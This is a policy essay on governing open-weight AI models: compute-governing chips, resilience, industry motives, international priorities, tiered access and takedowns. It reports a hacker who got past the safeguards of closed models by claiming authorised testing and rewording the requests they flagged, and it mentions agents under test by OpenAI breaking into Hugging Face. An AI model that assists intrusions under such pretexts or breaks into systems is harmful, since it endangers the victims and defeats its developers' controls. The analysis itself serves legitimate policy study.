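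A limit that applied to every capable model would do this kind of damage. But Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks when they target extreme capabilities or specific threats. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) similarly recommends controlling particular high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. A clinic in Brasília that uses a model to summarise patients' notes would lose little if the developer had left out advanced virology. Limits on hacking knowledge would do more harm, because that knowledge also helps programmers write secure software.

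Openness doesn't guarantee independence either. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the Chinese government decides, but its users still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

Gomes wants governments to put safeguards into AI chips instead of restricting weights. A chip would keep a signed record of large training runs and periodically renew its licence to operate. If it missed a check, it would run more slowly or lose some functions. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system and step up its scrutiny if a chip's records looked suspicious.

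This could help governments verify limits on how much computing power goes into new models, but it would be much less useful against altered variants. Gomes criticises the EU's rules for overlooking these variants, yet his own starting rules would miss them too, because they would record only training runs above a threshold. He acknowledges that his rules would also miss the many older chips already in use. He also warns that governments could abuse such controls to monitor legitimate research or shut down work they dislike.

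### Does resilience matter more than limits?

If dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, it seems wiser to prepare for them. Uren argues that governments should plan for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker didn't seem particularly skilled, and even edited his CV on the computer he used for the attacks.

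The safeguards on closed models hardly slowed him down. He told the models he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got what he wanted by rewording those requests. Uren believes the man could now do similar work with an open-weight model on his own machine.

History offers some support too. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because people could copy the code. Gomes thinks model weights resemble encryption software more than the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, which inspectors can find and count.

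The objection is largely right for hacking, because a country can fix its own software without a rival's agreement. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, since a new vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update. It also fails for fake nude pictures, because a child cannot become resilient to classmates who make them of her.

A government that gave up on limits would still need priorities, because it would have to choose between replacing old hospital computers, screening DNA orders and hiring investigators to trace abuse images. The case for resilience therefore counts more against release thresholds than against an agreed list of priorities.

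### Who profits from the alarm?

In mid-August 2026, days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned on his blog that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. In *The Defender's Window*, he urged companies to start using AI immediately to find and fix their own weaknesses. He said, as an example, that ChatGPT had found 13 problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within roughly an hour.

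A sceptic could read all of this as advertising, since OpenAI sells restricted hacking models and has an obvious interest in customers fearing free ones. Brockman recommended OpenAI's products by name, though he added that there were plenty of competitors. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public and was defending a valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*). On 3 September it hosted 300 security leaders at its headquarters, where Brockman was expected to announce wider access to its tools (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*). In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

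There may be lobbying as well. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats a claim by a single anonymous Axios source that leading laboratories or their allies ask the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. On the other side, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association successfully campaigned to defend open models. MacCarthy believes this partly explains why the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave such models out.

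A warning from people with a motive to exaggerate needs checking, and others have partly checked this one. Government testers in the United States and Japan, who don't sell models, confirmed that GLM-5.3 was good at building exploits, though it is too early to tell whether the model has greatly accelerated attacks.

Brockman also admitted that the break-in at Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing had shown that the company "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks before he published this admission. AI companies' warnings are worth hearing because they see their own models first, but neither they nor the companies that sell chips for open models should decide which risks governments put first.

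### Would rivals reveal what they fear most?

A government that ranks its worst fears honestly may show enemies where to strike, for example by revealing to hostile hackers that it worries most about its water systems. It might also hide a concern because it hopes to exploit the same weakness elsewhere. Years of diplomacy over hacking give little reason for optimism. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) lists slow progress, difficulty in prioritising threats and weak enforcement among the lessons from that field.

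But countries can agree on broad categories without revealing much. China and the United States have both publicly named biological weapons as a danger of AI without having to say which pathogen worried them most. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing each country's AI safety institute with its security agencies. The institute could use secret information to design its tests, then share general guidance with other countries.

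Agreeing on priorities would work better for biological weapons than for hacking. Both governments want to keep terrorists from starting a pandemic, but both also have their own hackers and might prefer a rival's software to stay vulnerable. They would find it easier to cooperate against fraud gangs and attacks on hospitals than on anything close to espionage.

### Would common harms crowd out rare disasters?

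A committee that looked for risks both severe and likely, as the Beijing statement recommends, might fill its list with fraud and fake images because their victims can be counted, and leave engineered pandemics near the bottom until one happened. Officials also have a personal incentive to work on problems where they can show results before the next budget.

So far, the opposite has happened in rules for AI developers, which mostly omit fraud but cover biological weapons, even though no AI-assisted biological attack has been confirmed. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments can agree to deal with a rare danger before a catastrophe. The crowding-out objection is still a good reason to keep two lists, one of possible catastrophes for decisions about model releases and one of common harms for police and hosting sites.

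A list of priorities needs more detail than a heading such as "biological weapons", because governments could agree to put that first and still disagree about which models to test. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies studied specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while the research institute RAND studied general language models and saw more. Both agreed that an attacker still needed considerable expertise.

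### The proposed remedies

In a tiered system, safety evidence determines how widely a developer may share a model. Özcan and colleagues would leave most open-weight models freely available. For models above certain danger thresholds, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as scientists apply for access to medical records in the UK Biobank. Others might use a model in a closed test environment without receiving its weights. If developers couldn't make a model safe to release, they would have to keep it closed.

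The proposal addresses an inconsistency between AI companies. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. By July, DeepSeek's freely available R1 model was scoring higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability, though the index doesn't measure that danger directly. Common standards would at least require both companies to answer the same questions.

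Approved downloads are the weakest part of the plan. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Leaked medical data can't be recalled either, but a leaked model can help attackers everywhere. For the most dangerous models, it is much safer to let people use them without downloading them. The system also depends on governments or companies agreeing on thresholds, which Özcan and colleagues accept will take time.

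MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety review and make hosting sites and cloud companies enforce the ban. He compares the objection that criminals would ignore the ban to the argument that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. He is right that a ban would deter most companies and casual users, but he goes too far in saying that attackers would have to use a hosting site or a cloud service. People can share weights directly and run many models on their own computers.

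Malware takedowns give a fair idea of what removing altered models from Hugging Face could achieve. Police disrupted the Bumblebee malware service in May 2024, but it was back by October. Another service, DanaBot, returned within six months. Uren reports that these operations still wasted criminals' time and made them more suspicious of each other. Removing altered models would probably have a similarly limited but useful effect. It would help most against abuse images, because many offenders rely on models that others have specialised for making such images.

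OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, services that run models, businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. This requirement could cover a company hosting GLM-5.3 for paying customers, but it would be almost impossible to enforce against a criminal with his own copy.

A national ban cannot reach foreign hosts and developers, so MacCarthy also recommends cooperation between the United States and China. He expects this cooperation to last if it stays "clear, narrow, and technical", and cites the two countries' existing work against child abuse networks and cyber scam centres. To give Chinese companies a reason to comply, he would make safety reviews a condition of selling any AI model, open or closed, in the United States.

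That might influence Z.ai, which sells access to its models and wants foreign users. It would have less effect on a company that publishes weights and doesn't need American customers. The United States would also be in a weak position to ask for Chinese reviews while leaving open-weight models out of its own.

Putting defence first requires the least agreement. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, an open letter from August 2026, calls on AI companies to give defenders access to capable models, along with money, training and practical help, especially where critical services have few resources. A hospital that gets this help is safer even if diplomacy fails and developers keep publishing stronger models. Governments can apply the same approach to biological weapons by having companies screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Defence against abuse images mainly means finding and removing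 them and prosecuting the people who make them.
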